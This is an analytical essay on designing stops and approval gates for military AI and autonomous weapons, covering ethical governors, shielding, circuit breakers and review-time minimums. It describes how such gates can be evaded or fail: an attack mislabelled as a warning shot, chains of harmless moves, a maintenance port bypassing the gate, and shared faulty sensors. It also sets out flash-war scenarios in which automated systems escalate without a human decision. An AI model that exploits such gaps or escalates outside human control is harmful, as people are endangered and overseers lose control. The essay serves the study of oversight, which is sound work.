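In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that sits between an armed robot's decision software and its weapons. It blocks lethal action that violates any encoded prohibition from the laws of war, and also requires a positive instruction to engage under the mission's rules. If its logic is correct, the robot can't fire when the encoded rules forbid it. But the robot's sensors have to correctly identify combatants and hospitals, for example, and programmers have to express concepts such as proportionality in a form that software can calculate. Arkin tested the idea in simulation, and no military is publicly known to have fielded it.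 The governor would also be incomplete as a tripwire because it can allow the robot to fire without a human's approval.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, pairs a high-performance controller with a simple backup that engineers can verify. The engineers calculate the set of states from which the backup can still bring the machine to safety, and a monitor switches to the backup before the machine leaves that set. This guarantees safety if the sensors measure the machine's state accurately, the physical model is right and the switch happens quickly enough. The US Air Force has used a related approach on the F-16 since 2014, in which software takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground.

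Simplex works less well for a crisis between states. Engineers can calculate how much height an F-16 needs to recover from a dive, but there is no formula for the last moment when a confrontation can still be defused. There may also be no safe backup, since the other state can interpret a ship's withdrawal as a signal too.

Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Researchers write a safety rule in formal logic and use it to generate a "shield" that removes or replaces any action that could lead to a violation. The software then can't break the rule, even while it is still learning, as long as the researchers' simplified model of the environment covers what really happens and the sensors correctly identify the system's state. Most of this work is still done in simulation. The method suits a rule such as "never fire unless an approval has arrived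 since the target last changed", but not "never escalate", because nobody has formally defined escalation.

Oktenli's own software belongs to the same family. Oktenli, in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a proposal to the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, calculates a trust score τ between 0 and 1, based largely on how well a vehicle's sensors agree. It then computes the vehicle's authority as

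A = A_base × G(τ) × D(Δτ) × τ

where A_base is the starting level, G is a gate that depends on trust, and D is a damping factor that depends on how trust is changing. The result puts the vehicle at full speed, half speed, or quarter speed with a return home, or switches off its motors.

In his 350 simulated runs, 3.4 percent of actions were unsafe, compared with 18.7 percent with Simplex switching and 42.3 percent with a simple on/off threshold. These figures are weak evidence for a military tripwire. He produced them himself, has filed provisional patents on the design, and says the work is at the simulation and formal verification stage. His proposed physical test defines an "unsafe action" as a motor command that exceeds the speed or turning limit for the vehicle's current authority. If the simulations used the same definition, they measured whether a vehicle kept to those limits. He would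 also accept an unsafe rate on real hardware of up to three times the simulated rate, or about 10 percent.

The hardware layout of Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* is more directly useful. One computer runs the planning software and another controls the motors. The second computer also enforces the limits and runs a watchdog, a timer that triggers a motor shutdown if the first computer stops responding. The rover costs less than $500. The testbed's page describes the hardware as still being procured and assembled, while the DARPA proposal calls it operational, perhaps because they were written at different times. Neither reports results from physical tests.

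*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) tested an approval gate on simulated requests to AI systems that control physical machines. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, and all of those requests went ahead without it. This result was almost guaranteed by the design, but it confirms that nothing else in the system would have stopped the requests. The approvals were random signals, so the experiment did not test whether a human would have chosen well.

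Approval gates are already common in commercial software. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found at least one in each of 15 production systems that let AI agents act on a user's behalf. Many of these products let users loosen the gate. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes, for example, how the coding tool Claude Code has settings that range from asking approval for every dangerous action to asking for none. That is reasonable for a programmer who can restore a deleted file. On a weapon, switching off the gate would have to require approval from someone other than the operator.

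### A patrol vessel in a disputed strait

In a hypothetical case, a navy sends an uncrewed patrol vessel into a strait that a neighbouring state also claims. The vessel has cameras, a search radar, a fire-control radar, a gun and a few missiles. An AI system on board steers it and proposes actions. A watch officer supervises it from shore, and a crewed ship with a boarding team is half an hour away.

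The navy sorts the vessel's actions by how easily it could undo them and how much harm they could do, the two dimensions that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* uses for software agents. The entries below are invented for illustration.

| Action | Approver | Hold time | Default on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposition inside the assigned area | None; the watch officer receives a notice | None | Proceed |
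| Lock the fire-control radar onto a ship | Watch officer | 30 seconds | Abort and keep watching with the search radar |
| Fire a warning shot | Task group commander | 2 minutes | Abort and open the distance |
| Support a boarding | Task group commander and a legal adviser | 30 minutes | Hold and follow the other ship |
| Strike a shore battery | Fleet commander and defence minister | 10 minutes | Abort and leave the battery's range |

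Repositioning can proceed without an approver only because the area keeps the vessel away from the neighbour's coast. Crossing the line the neighbour claims would be a separate row. The radar lock needs an approver even though it damages nothing, because crews often treat it as the last step before an attack. Japan and South Korea argued for weeks in 2018 and 2019 about whether a South Korean destroyer had locked its radar onto a Japanese patrol aircraft.

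The boarding is the only row where the default is to hold, because following a ship for another half hour keeps the option open with little downside. It involves a lawyer because the uncrewed vessel's legal status is unclear. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* cites a 2025 thesis by Lars Okmark, which found that maritime law has no clear way to establish an uncrewed vessel's nationality. The law of the sea calls for ships to be "properly manned" and under a master, so the other state might dispute the vessel's right to take part in a boarding.

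The hold times in the table are maximum waits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has instead proposed a minimum of five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Every hold in the table is longer than that, but a commander could still approve a warning shot after one second.

The gate on the vessel could use the following procedure.

```
when the AI requests an action:
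    work out the action from the actual command, not the AI's label
    if the action is forbidden or not in the table:
        refuse, log, stop
    find its row in the table
    if the row has no approver:
        release, notify, log, stop
    send the request, the evidence and the alternatives to the approver
    wait for an answer until the hold time runs out
    if the approver refuses:
        abort, log, stop
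    if nobody answers:
        apply the default on silence, log, stop
    if the approver consents:
        check the target, the evidence and the orders again
        if any of them has changed in a way that matters:
            cancel the approval and start again
        release this one action, log, stop
```

The second check after approval comes from work on software agents. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, point out that an approval can be out of date by the time the system acts on it. Their design ties each approval to the facts it was based on and cancels the approval if those facts change. Some of them work for a company in this field, and they do not claim that their tests show the design works in production.

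Suppose that at 02:14 a fast boat heads straight for the vessel and the AI requests a warning shot. Its command aims the gun at the water ahead of the boat. The gate finds the warning-shot row and sends the task group commander the radar track, a camera image, and two alternatives (sounding the horn and moving away), and the two-minute hold begins.

The commander approves after 80 seconds, but the boat had turned away 20 seconds earlier. When the gate checks again, the boat's track no longer matches the one in the request, so the gate cancels the approval and the gun stays locked. If the boat had kept coming, the gate would have released the gun for one burst in the approved direction, and the release would have expired seconds later. If the commander hadn't answered, the vessel would have aborted at 02:16 and moved away.

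The direction of fire matters because the same gun fires warning shots and lethal ones, with a few degrees' difference in aim. If the gate only unlocked the gun, approval for a warning shot would also permit an attack. The gate also has to check the command that reaches the gun, because if it relied on the AI's description, an attack mislabelled as a warning shot would get through.

Designers would still have to decide which changes cancel an approval. A boat at sea changes position every second, so a gate that restarted the approval process each time would never let the vessel fire. If the gate ignored all but large changes, it might let the vessel fire at a boat that was already slowing down.

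An unanswered request is another difficult case. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a software agent can then ask again, take a safe default or abort. All three are possible on the vessel, though an enemy who jams its link to shore could force it to use the default for every request. The guide also suggests that developers consider automatic approval for actions that users always approve. This would be a bad idea on a patrol vessel. A watch officer might approve a hundred radar locks in a quiet year, and the next one, during a crisis, would then go ahead without human review.

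### What a gate can miss

The procedure above examines one request at a time, so it can miss a series of harmless requests that add up to a dangerous move. The patrol vessel could reposition six times inside its assigned area without approval and end up between a foreign coastguard ship and its harbour. It could then request a radar lock, and the watch officer might agree because the request looks ordinary. The whole sequence would look to the coastguard captain like the start of an attack.

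Oktenli recognises this problem and says that the harm lies in the trajectory, but grading each action by its target doesn't solve it, because every step in the example except the last has a low-risk target. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that rules restricting single actions can't express a policy that depends on what came before. It proposes a policy that evaluates the whole path so far, calls in a human when the path looks wrong, and shows the approver the relevant history. For the vessel, the gate could keep a record of the past hour and treat a radar lock after a blocking manoeuvre as more serious than a radar lock alone. Someone would still have to specify which sequences are dangerous, which is much harder than listing single acts.

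A path check also conflicts with containment. Ten vessels could surround a ship by each making one small move, and each vessel's gate would receive only one routine request. A central gate that tracked all ten could catch this, but it would be the kind of single point of failure that Torges wants to avoid. A compromise might let each vessel's gate refuse on its own, while a central monitor could only add restrictions. An attacker who took over the monitor could then stop the fleet but couldn't make it fire.

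The gate must also control every route to the weapon. Bhadane and colleagues state that their guarantee covers only the actions registered with their system, and only if the system intercepts all of them and receives the relevant updates. A maintenance port that can fire the gun directly would bypass the approval procedure.

Shared sensors are probably the hardest limitation to remove. If the gate uses the same radar and cameras as the AI, the same sensor errors will usually mislead both. Suppose the AI misidentifies 5 percent of approaching boats as threats. A check with independent sensors that caught nine out of ten of these mistakes would reduce the figure to 0.5 percent, but a check using the same faulty data might leave it close to 5 percent. A commander ashore may be no more able to catch the mistake, since the image on the screen came from the same camera. IAPS's *AI Decision Support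 Systems* warns that such systems can lead to misidentified targets and unintended escalation even when a human formally remains in control.

Oktenli's trust score compares sensors with each other, which helps when one fails and its readings differ from the rest. It helps much less when fog degrades all of them or an adversary feeds them consistent false data. For the strike on the shore battery, the navy could require evidence from a source that the vessel doesn't control, such as a satellite or a crewed aircraft. That would take longer, and the ten-minute hold might run out before the second source provided any evidence.

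## The case for automatic pauses and minimum review times

A gate that checks one action at a time can miss a confrontation that builds from many small moves. Some writers conclude that the main danger is speed, and that if two forces react to each other faster than their commanders can follow, a control should slow events down instead of checking each action separately. One proposal is a circuit breaker, an automatic pause that starts when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. Another is a minimum time for human review before a lethal action. As far as public sources show, no military has adopted either as a general check on escalation.

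### How a flash war would start

The term "flash war" comes from "flash crash", a collapse in market prices within minutes as trading programs react to each other. Paul Scharre made an early version of the argument in an article carried by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2018), noting that regulators can halt trading in a stock if its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such safeguard.

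In a hypothetical case, two navies face each other in a strait. One navy's software detects the other's drones changing formation and moves its own interceptors forward. The second navy's software classifies this as preparation for an attack and turns on its fire-control radars. The first navy's system jams the radars, which also cuts the link to the second navy's drones. Those drones are programmed to attack any source of jamming if they lose contact, and the first shots come about twenty seconds after the change of formation. Every step followed rules that a commander had approved, but nobody decided to start a battle. Parts of this are already possible. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that many drones and other weapons have fully automated engagement modes.

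A flash war requires systems that are fast and also tend to answer with more force than they met. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each response is 10 percent stronger than the action it answers. If human staffs exchange ten responses over several days, the confrontation becomes about 2.6 times as intense (1.1¹⁰), and leaders have days to notice. Machines that respond every two seconds exchange 30 responses in a minute, which makes it about 17 times as intense (1.1³⁰). If each response is instead 10 percent weaker than the last, the same machines reduce the confrontation to about 4 percent of its starting level in that minute (0.9³⁰).

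*Preventing a flash war*, by Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, gives a reason to expect this tendency. It draws a comparison with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. A system built to maximise the chance of winning a battle may favour escalation for the same reason. The comparison depends on what designers tell the system to maximise, and a system that also took into account the harm of a wider war might choose differently.

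They also describe a slower route to escalation, in which people still make the decisions. In their example, an AI system warns that Russian tanks are crossing the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that connects Poland to Lithuania, and proposes several responses. Commanders have only minutes, too little time to verify the report or consult their contingency plans, so they may accept the system's assessment. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that autonomous weapons make unintended escalation more likely by cutting the time from detection to firing from minutes to seconds.

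Stopping a war may be as hard as avoiding the first shots. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre asked how anyone would end a war "happening at superhuman speeds" and said there were no good answers yet.

### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose an "escalation metric" that could combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts, and the variety of weapons in use. Arms treaties would require every military AI system to contain a breaker linked to this metric. If the fighting escalated too rapidly, the breaker would pause or scale back offensive action by autonomous weapons and AI decision systems on all sides. Intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance would continue, so commanders could see what was happening while deciding what to do.

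The article gives no formula, limit or length for the pause. A simple version of the metric might be

E = a·ln(N) + b·F + c·W

where N is the number of combatants, F the number of fronts, W the number of weapon types, and a, b and c are weights that the negotiators choose. The breaker could respond to the level of E or to how quickly E rises, and the article uses language that fits both. A limit on the level could keep the breaker tripped for the whole of a large war. A limit on the rate fits the worry about tempo better, but a state could avoid it by escalating slowly.

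A bigger problem is that these three quantities measure the size of a war. In the strait, the ships and drones were there from the start, so none of the quantities would change much before the first shots, and the breaker would react too late to the kind of event it was meant to prevent. It would probably work better to count how many times the two sides' machines had responded to each other without a human decision, but each navy would know only its own half of that count.

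Surveillance during a pause can also look like preparation for a strike, because an adversary who sees a drone overhead can't tell whether it is being used to check that the pause is holding or to find targets to hit afterward. A mutual pause might therefore need to limit where surveillance aircraft may fly.

The authors themselves discuss two difficulties. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, but nobody has that power over a battlefield. They propose a treaty and cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. Its inspectors can visit factories and take samples, but compliance with a rule about software is much harder to verify. Syria also used chemical weapons again after becoming a member.

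An aggressor could also achieve its aims while staying under the limit. The paper suggests that the metric could include subtler forms of aggression and that the rules could let defenders respond in proportion. In many crises, though, both governments think they are defending themselves, so both would claim this exception and the pause might not stop anything. The paper also accepts that a defender may suffer a short-term tactical defeat, because a pause would keep a skirmish from becoming a wider war. Accepting that defeat could be reasonable if it meant a damaged patrol boat, but it would be a very bad choice for Taiwan if the pause began after Chinese paratroopers had seized an airfield and before the defenders could counterattack.

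### What happened when stock markets tried it

Financial markets offer an analogy with a long record. On 6 May 2010 a large fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the fund's program was set to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time". Thirteen minutes after the selling began, standing orders to buy had fallen below 1 percent of their level that morning. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could place and cancel orders but no trades could go through. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and soon began to recover.

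This seems to be good evidence that a very short pause can work. Slides from the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, also date the rebound to the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program kept selling for about another six minutes, so the market recovered while the original cause was still present. The pause gave buyers time to return, and low prices gave them a reason to. No comparable group profits from calming a military crisis, except perhaps political leaders, who would need far longer than five seconds.

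The crash fits the flash-war story less well than supporters suggest. Brown, Gould and Hamilton say investigators found that high-frequency trading algorithms were its main drivers, but add that the definitive cause remains elusive. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. On this account, one badly specified program overwhelmed the traders who would normally absorb a sale. The military counterpart would be a single system that carries out its orders without regard to their effect, and limiting that system might prevent the problem more easily than a breaker covering both armies.

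The five-second pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares and funds kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most prices had recovered by 3:08 that afternoon. In June 2010, regulators responded by requiring every US exchange to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. The exchanges also cancelled many of the most extreme trades from the crash. Nobody can cancel a missile strike, so a military breaker, unlike a market breaker, would have to act before serious damage happened.

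The next major US test came in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent below the previous day's close on four days, and each time all US share trading stopped for 15 minutes. Exchanges and trading firms later concluded in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market without causing harm. On three of the four days, the market still closed below the level at which it had halted. That doesn't show that the halts failed, because the pandemic gave prices a real reason to fall, which a pause couldn't remove. But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped functioning, and says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

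China's experience was much worse. From 4 January 2016, a 5 percent fall in its main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent fall stopped it for the rest of the day. The index crossed both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell 5 percent by 9:42, then reached 7 percent within a minute or two of trading resuming, according to SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* and DW. The market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. That evening the regulator suspended the circuit breaker, saying it wasn't the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Analysts told Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) that the limits were too low and too close together.

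### The rush before a halt

The Chinese regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect with a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. Investors can't sell during a halt, even as news keeps arriving, so they want to hold fewer shares when it starts. To find buyers, they have to accept lower prices, which makes a halt more likely and gives others a reason to sell.

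US futures data from 2013 to 2020 broadly fit the model. As the market moved closer to a limit, prices became more volatile and further falls more likely. Other evidence is mixed. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, find that the Chinese halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* finds no magnet effect between China's 5 and 7 percent limits. The World Federation of Exchanges found that US traders tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020. The Federation represents the exchanges that run such breakers, so it has an interest in the answer. But independent researchers also disagree, so the effect probably depends on the market and the limits.

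In a war, a magnet effect would mean commanders rushing to attack before a pause. Suppose a commander plans to destroy six air-defence sites over two days and sees the escalation metric nearing its limit. A pause would leave the remaining sites intact and give the enemy time to move them, so the commander strikes all six at once, which pushes the metric over the limit. The enemy's commander can make the same calculation and may fire even earlier. Something similar happens before ordinary ceasefires. In August 2006, Israel expanded its ground offensive in Lebanon in the last days before a UN ceasefire that both sides knew was coming.

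Militaries might have a stronger incentive than traders to rush to act before an automatic pause takes effect, because a trader caught by a halt may lose money, while a force stopped at the wrong moment may lose ships it can't replace. A pause could also help the losing side, which might open a small new front just to trigger one and gain time to regroup.

Chen recommends setting a limit wide enough that ordinary fluctuations don't reach it, and watching for direct signs of disorder as well as price movements. This suggests that a military breaker should ignore routine exchanges of fire and watch for signs that commanders have lost control, such as automated responses that nobody has reviewed. Keeping the exact limit secret might reduce the rush to act before it is reached, but a treaty could hardly keep it secret, since each side would need to know the limit to build its breaker.

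### Five seconds before a lethal action

A minimum review time needs no metric. Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote the group's proposal to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The minimum would apply by default to attacks on people or platforms such as ships and aircraft when the decision isn't time-critical. It would exclude systems that intercept incoming munitions, including the active protection systems that defend tanks against rockets within milliseconds. Operational commanders could waive the minimum or require longer reviews.

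Viteznik argues that people retaking control of an automated car need at least about three seconds to gain even minimal awareness of the traffic, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. For an upper bound, she cites combat studies in which position updates arriving about ten seconds late made it harder to tell friend from foe. Five seconds falls between these figures.

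The driving research supports a longer minimum review time at least as well as it supports five seconds. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a map and judge their relative speeds. Participants' accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgment of speed was still improving at 20. They were from an engineering university, knew what the task would be, and had nothing to distract them, so the researchers warn that other people may need longer. The researchers also decline to recommend a general warning time, because it depends so much on how complex the traffic is.

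Studies of whether drivers notice danger are even less encouraging. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, drivers needed at least eight seconds' warning to anticipate hidden hazards as well as drivers who had been in control throughout. Those who were always in control detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than those with four seconds' warning. *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, compared warnings of four and six seconds. Drivers who had been playing a game on a tablet looked at 29 percent of the hidden hazards after a four-second warning and 47 percent after a six-second one. Drivers also vary widely in how quickly they retake control, taking between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency in an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton reported by EE World. A minimum review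 time close to the average would leave many people unready.

Some differences between an approver's task and a driver's suggest that the approver needs less time, and others suggest more. A weapons operator may have followed a contact for ten minutes before the recommendation appears, so the five seconds would add to what the operator already knows. Drivers in these studies often start with no idea of what is on the road. But a driver can see the danger directly, while the operator has to decide whether to trust a label on a screen without seeing the evidence behind it. Judging escalation also means predicting how another government will react. Lu and colleagues say their experiment mostly tested perception, the most basic level of awareness, and only indirectly the ability to predict what happens next.

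The ten-second upper bound is also weak. It comes from studies of stale data, but a system can keep updating a target's position while someone reviews the recommendation. The risk of waiting longer depends on how soon the target will shoot or disappear, which varies too much for a single limit to suit every case.

Five seconds is enough for an alert operator to catch a gross error, such as a target marker on the wrong side of a border, and cancel the attack. Software could use the same time to query a transponder or compare the track with another sensor's data. Five seconds isn't enough to ask an analyst where a label came from or to call a superior. The floor would also slow a flash war only slightly. In the earlier arithmetic, 30 responses took one minute at two seconds each. At five seconds each, they would take two and a half minutes, which is still too short for a head of government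 to get involved.

A five-second minimum for each engagement doesn't guarantee that an operator spends five seconds reviewing it. If 20 recommendations reach one operator in a minute, each can wait at least five seconds, yet the operator has an average of only three seconds for each. A better rule would limit how many recommendations a person may receive in a given period. The minimum also doesn't specify what happens if the operator does nothing, so it works as a tripwire only if the system then holds or aborts.

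The exclusion for incoming munitions is reasonable, but software often decides whether something is an incoming munition. In one of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile, so the exclusion might have applied just when a delay was most valuable. The waiver raises a similar concern, since commanders would be most likely to use it in a fast-moving crisis.

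### Pausing alone and pausing together

A government can adopt the five-second floor without waiting for other countries to agree. Viteznik concedes that the floor would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded systems that engage at machine speed. But she points out that US air-defence systems already work with short supervisory windows and that slow data links impose delays anyway.

How well a unilateral pause works depends on what the other side is doing. If its systems are only reacting to the first side's moves, the pause breaks the loop by giving them nothing new to react to. If the other side has decided to attack, it will keep going and use the time. A commander often can't tell which is happening. Pausing only offensive action and leaving missile defences running can limit the danger.

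The 2010 crash is a warning about one exchange pausing alone. The New York Stock Exchange had a rule that slowed trading in a falling share, but other exchanges did not. Regulators suspected that this made the disruption worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. US exchanges have since worked hard to halt together. Their circuit breaker uses a single index, and every exchange follows the same limits. Participants test the procedure four times a year, and preparations for one test in 2019 revealed that the exchanges had different plans for reopening after a full-day halt. Even then, shares halted after a 7 percent fall, while the related futures had a 5 percent limit overnight. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reports that the futures exchange changed its limit to 7 percent in October 2020.

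These exchanges share a regulator and want the market to survive. Two hostile militaries would have neither advantage, but they would need most of the same arrangements. They would have to agree on a measurement that neither could manipulate and on the systems it covers, and each would need a way to see that the other had stopped. They would also need a channel for reporting accidents during the pause, and joint exercises to test whether their systems stop at the same time.

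Military pauses would also need a rule for restarting. After a 15-minute halt, US exchanges reopen with auctions that set a new price, and futures now resume five minutes earlier to give share traders some information. A military pause would need some equivalent, such as a call between commanders before either side resumes, because otherwise each side would have a reason to fire first as the pause ran out.

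## The case against hard-coded blocks

Fixed lists, approval gates and automatic pauses all set in advance when a system must stop and wait for a person. Some critics think this approval comes too late for human control, because software has already decided most of what matters by then. They want people to have more influence earlier in the process. Others accept that a person could usefully say no, but think a block that nobody on the spot can lift will get people killed and encourage attacks. They mostly want commanders to be free to act quickly.

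### Approval that comes too late

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University, which educates senior US officers, argued in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* in May 2026 that human approval can come too late. They call the rule that no machine may use lethal force without human approval a solution that is "as obvious as it is wrong". By the time a person decides whether to approve a strike, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. But requiring approval for each of those earlier steps would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

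The frigate captain in the earlier example sees a "missile battery about to fire" and three options. An approve button wouldn't bring back any option the software had left out.

Annett and Giordano propose Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, in which engineers translate a commander's intent into constraints and weights inside the software before an operation starts. They borrow the mathematics from signal processing. A system's behaviour is a spectrum, A(f), where f is how quickly a kind of behaviour changes. Low frequencies contain what stays constant during a mission, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies contain quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), turns each part up or down, and the result, S(f), is what the system actually does. If the weighting works like an ordinary filter, then

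S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends 30 drones to watch a disputed border, and nobody approves their individual turns. The commander sets W at 1 for the slow part, which includes staying on the home side, and at 0.3 for quick reactions. When a radar switches on across the border, the drones still turn towards it, but less sharply than they otherwise would. If fighting breaks out, the commander can raise W for quick reactions from 0.3 to 0.8.

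The paper also proposes using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A drone could be "near the border" to degree 0.7, and its freedom to act would shrink gradually as it got closer.

This suits movement, which comes in degrees, but it is harder to see how it would handle a missile launch, which can't be partial. A launch can also be a quick reaction with permanent consequences, so how fast a behaviour changes is a poor guide to the harm it can do. The article reports no test of the idea. It also uses S(f) for the system's behaviour in the text and for the supervisor's constraints in a caption, so the mathematics is probably closer to a metaphor than a design.

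### Setting the balance before deployment

Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, makes a related argument for the Modern War Institute. He imagines soldiers who have heard that a white van may be carrying fighters or explosives. Any white van they meet could be harmless, so they have to rely on cues such as its timing and movement. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model. If the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, he considers that intuition a poor basis for overriding the model.

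Any model that identifies threats must trade missed threats against false alarms. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 white vans pass through an area and 10 carry fighters. A sensitive setting flags 9 of the 10 along with 50 harmless vans, while a stricter one flags 6 of the 10 and 5 harmless vans. Santoro thinks senior leaders should choose between these settings in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because tired soldiers at different checkpoints would choose inconsistently.

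So he would replace the gate with a calibrated setting that leaders approve before deployment, and have operators watch for systemic failure. The operators would step in if software that normally flags 6 percent of vans started flagging 15 percent, but they wouldn't review each van.

Santoro expects people to ask who would be responsible for a wrongful strike. He answers that military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and that it could apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. He also considers his proposal compatible with Directive 3000.09, since the directive doesn't specify where in the process people must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

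### A model with five levels

A month before their SYNTHComm article, the same two National Defense University researchers published a more cautious version. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) matches the form of human involvement to how much the system does on its own.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does | What the authors require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Checking outputs before using them |
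| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts outcomes | Decides, relying partly on the ranking | Questioning the model's assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Oversees and can step in | Set intervention points and enforced reviews |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within a defined mission | Authorizes the design and the mission | Built-in constraints and clear accountability |
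| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex environments | Oversees strategy, away from the action | Validation before deployment and limits in doctrine |

A commander could move a system up or down these levels, requiring more human involvement for dangerous missions and allowing more autonomy for urgent ones. Under this model, it is unclear which level would apply in a crisis that is both dangerous and urgent, which is the case that matters most for escalation.

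This version also includes "mandatory human-in-the-loop checkpoints at defined escalation thresholds", which are effectively tripwires. The two articles are compatible if the checkpoint comes before the software has narrowed the options. On the frigate, for example, it could come when the system proposes to switch from watching the coast to tracking targets on it. Read this way, the argument about timing supports putting a tripwire early in the chain and showing the approver more than a recommendation, rather than having no tripwire.

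### What designers can't foresee

Rules set at design time only cover situations the designers considered. Suppose a navy sets up its drones in March to follow any foreign ship that leaves a disputed reef. In October, the two governments secretly agree to withdraw from the reef. The drones follow the departing ships closely, as designed, and the other navy suspects a trap. A duty officer who had seen that morning's diplomatic cables would have stopped the drones.

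Santoro replies to such objections that if a situation is too novel for a model trained on extensive data, a single operator under extreme pressure is unlikely to do better. His argument is good for identifying vans, but he is describing an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", and an approver for escalatory moves can be someone who knows about the negotiations. The approver can also wait. A gate that aborts by default, as Oktenli proposes, can be useful even when the approver's judgment is no better than the machine's, because it delays an act that nobody can undo.

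A different limitation of watching for systemic failure is that it requires many cases. After reviewing a few hundred vans, an operator can tell that the software is flagging too many. But a system that misreads a rival's early-warning radar might cause escalation with its first error.

Rules of engagement already set out in advance when soldiers may fire, and they often require a higher commander's approval for certain weapons or targets. Software could follow the same pattern, with most behaviour set at design time and a few actions held for approval. A gate outside the AI would still be useful for those few actions, since constraints inside the AI might fail along with it.

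### The cost of a delay

The other main objection is that a block can stop an action that was right. Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, gave two examples in May 2026, when he testified that Directive 3000.09 should be updated. Senator Joni Ernst had asked whether the rules were keeping pace with the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields large numbers of uncrewed systems. The department had asked to raise the group's budget from $225 million to about $55 billion in one year.

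According to The Cipher Brief, Michael's two examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield. He hopes Golden Dome's space-based interceptors could hit a Chinese hypersonic missile in the first 90 seconds after launch, before it separates into decoys and several munitions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that satellites need 30 seconds to detect and track the missile and the interceptor needs 45 seconds to reach it. That leaves 15 seconds for everything else, so if the system had to wait 30 seconds for approval, the interceptor would arrive too late.

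This is a strong argument against requiring approval for each interception, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't require that. Michael's complaint makes more sense as an objection to rules that treat different systems the same way and change too slowly. He told the senators that autonomous systems carry different levels of risk and that policy has to account for them. A tripwire that held strikes on another state's territory for human approval but let missile defences fire would account for those differences.

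### Target volume and jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine has more experience with these trade-offs than almost any other country. A separate opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses drone and camera video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide how to use scarce munitions, but the article questions whether this validation can remain meaningful at such volumes.

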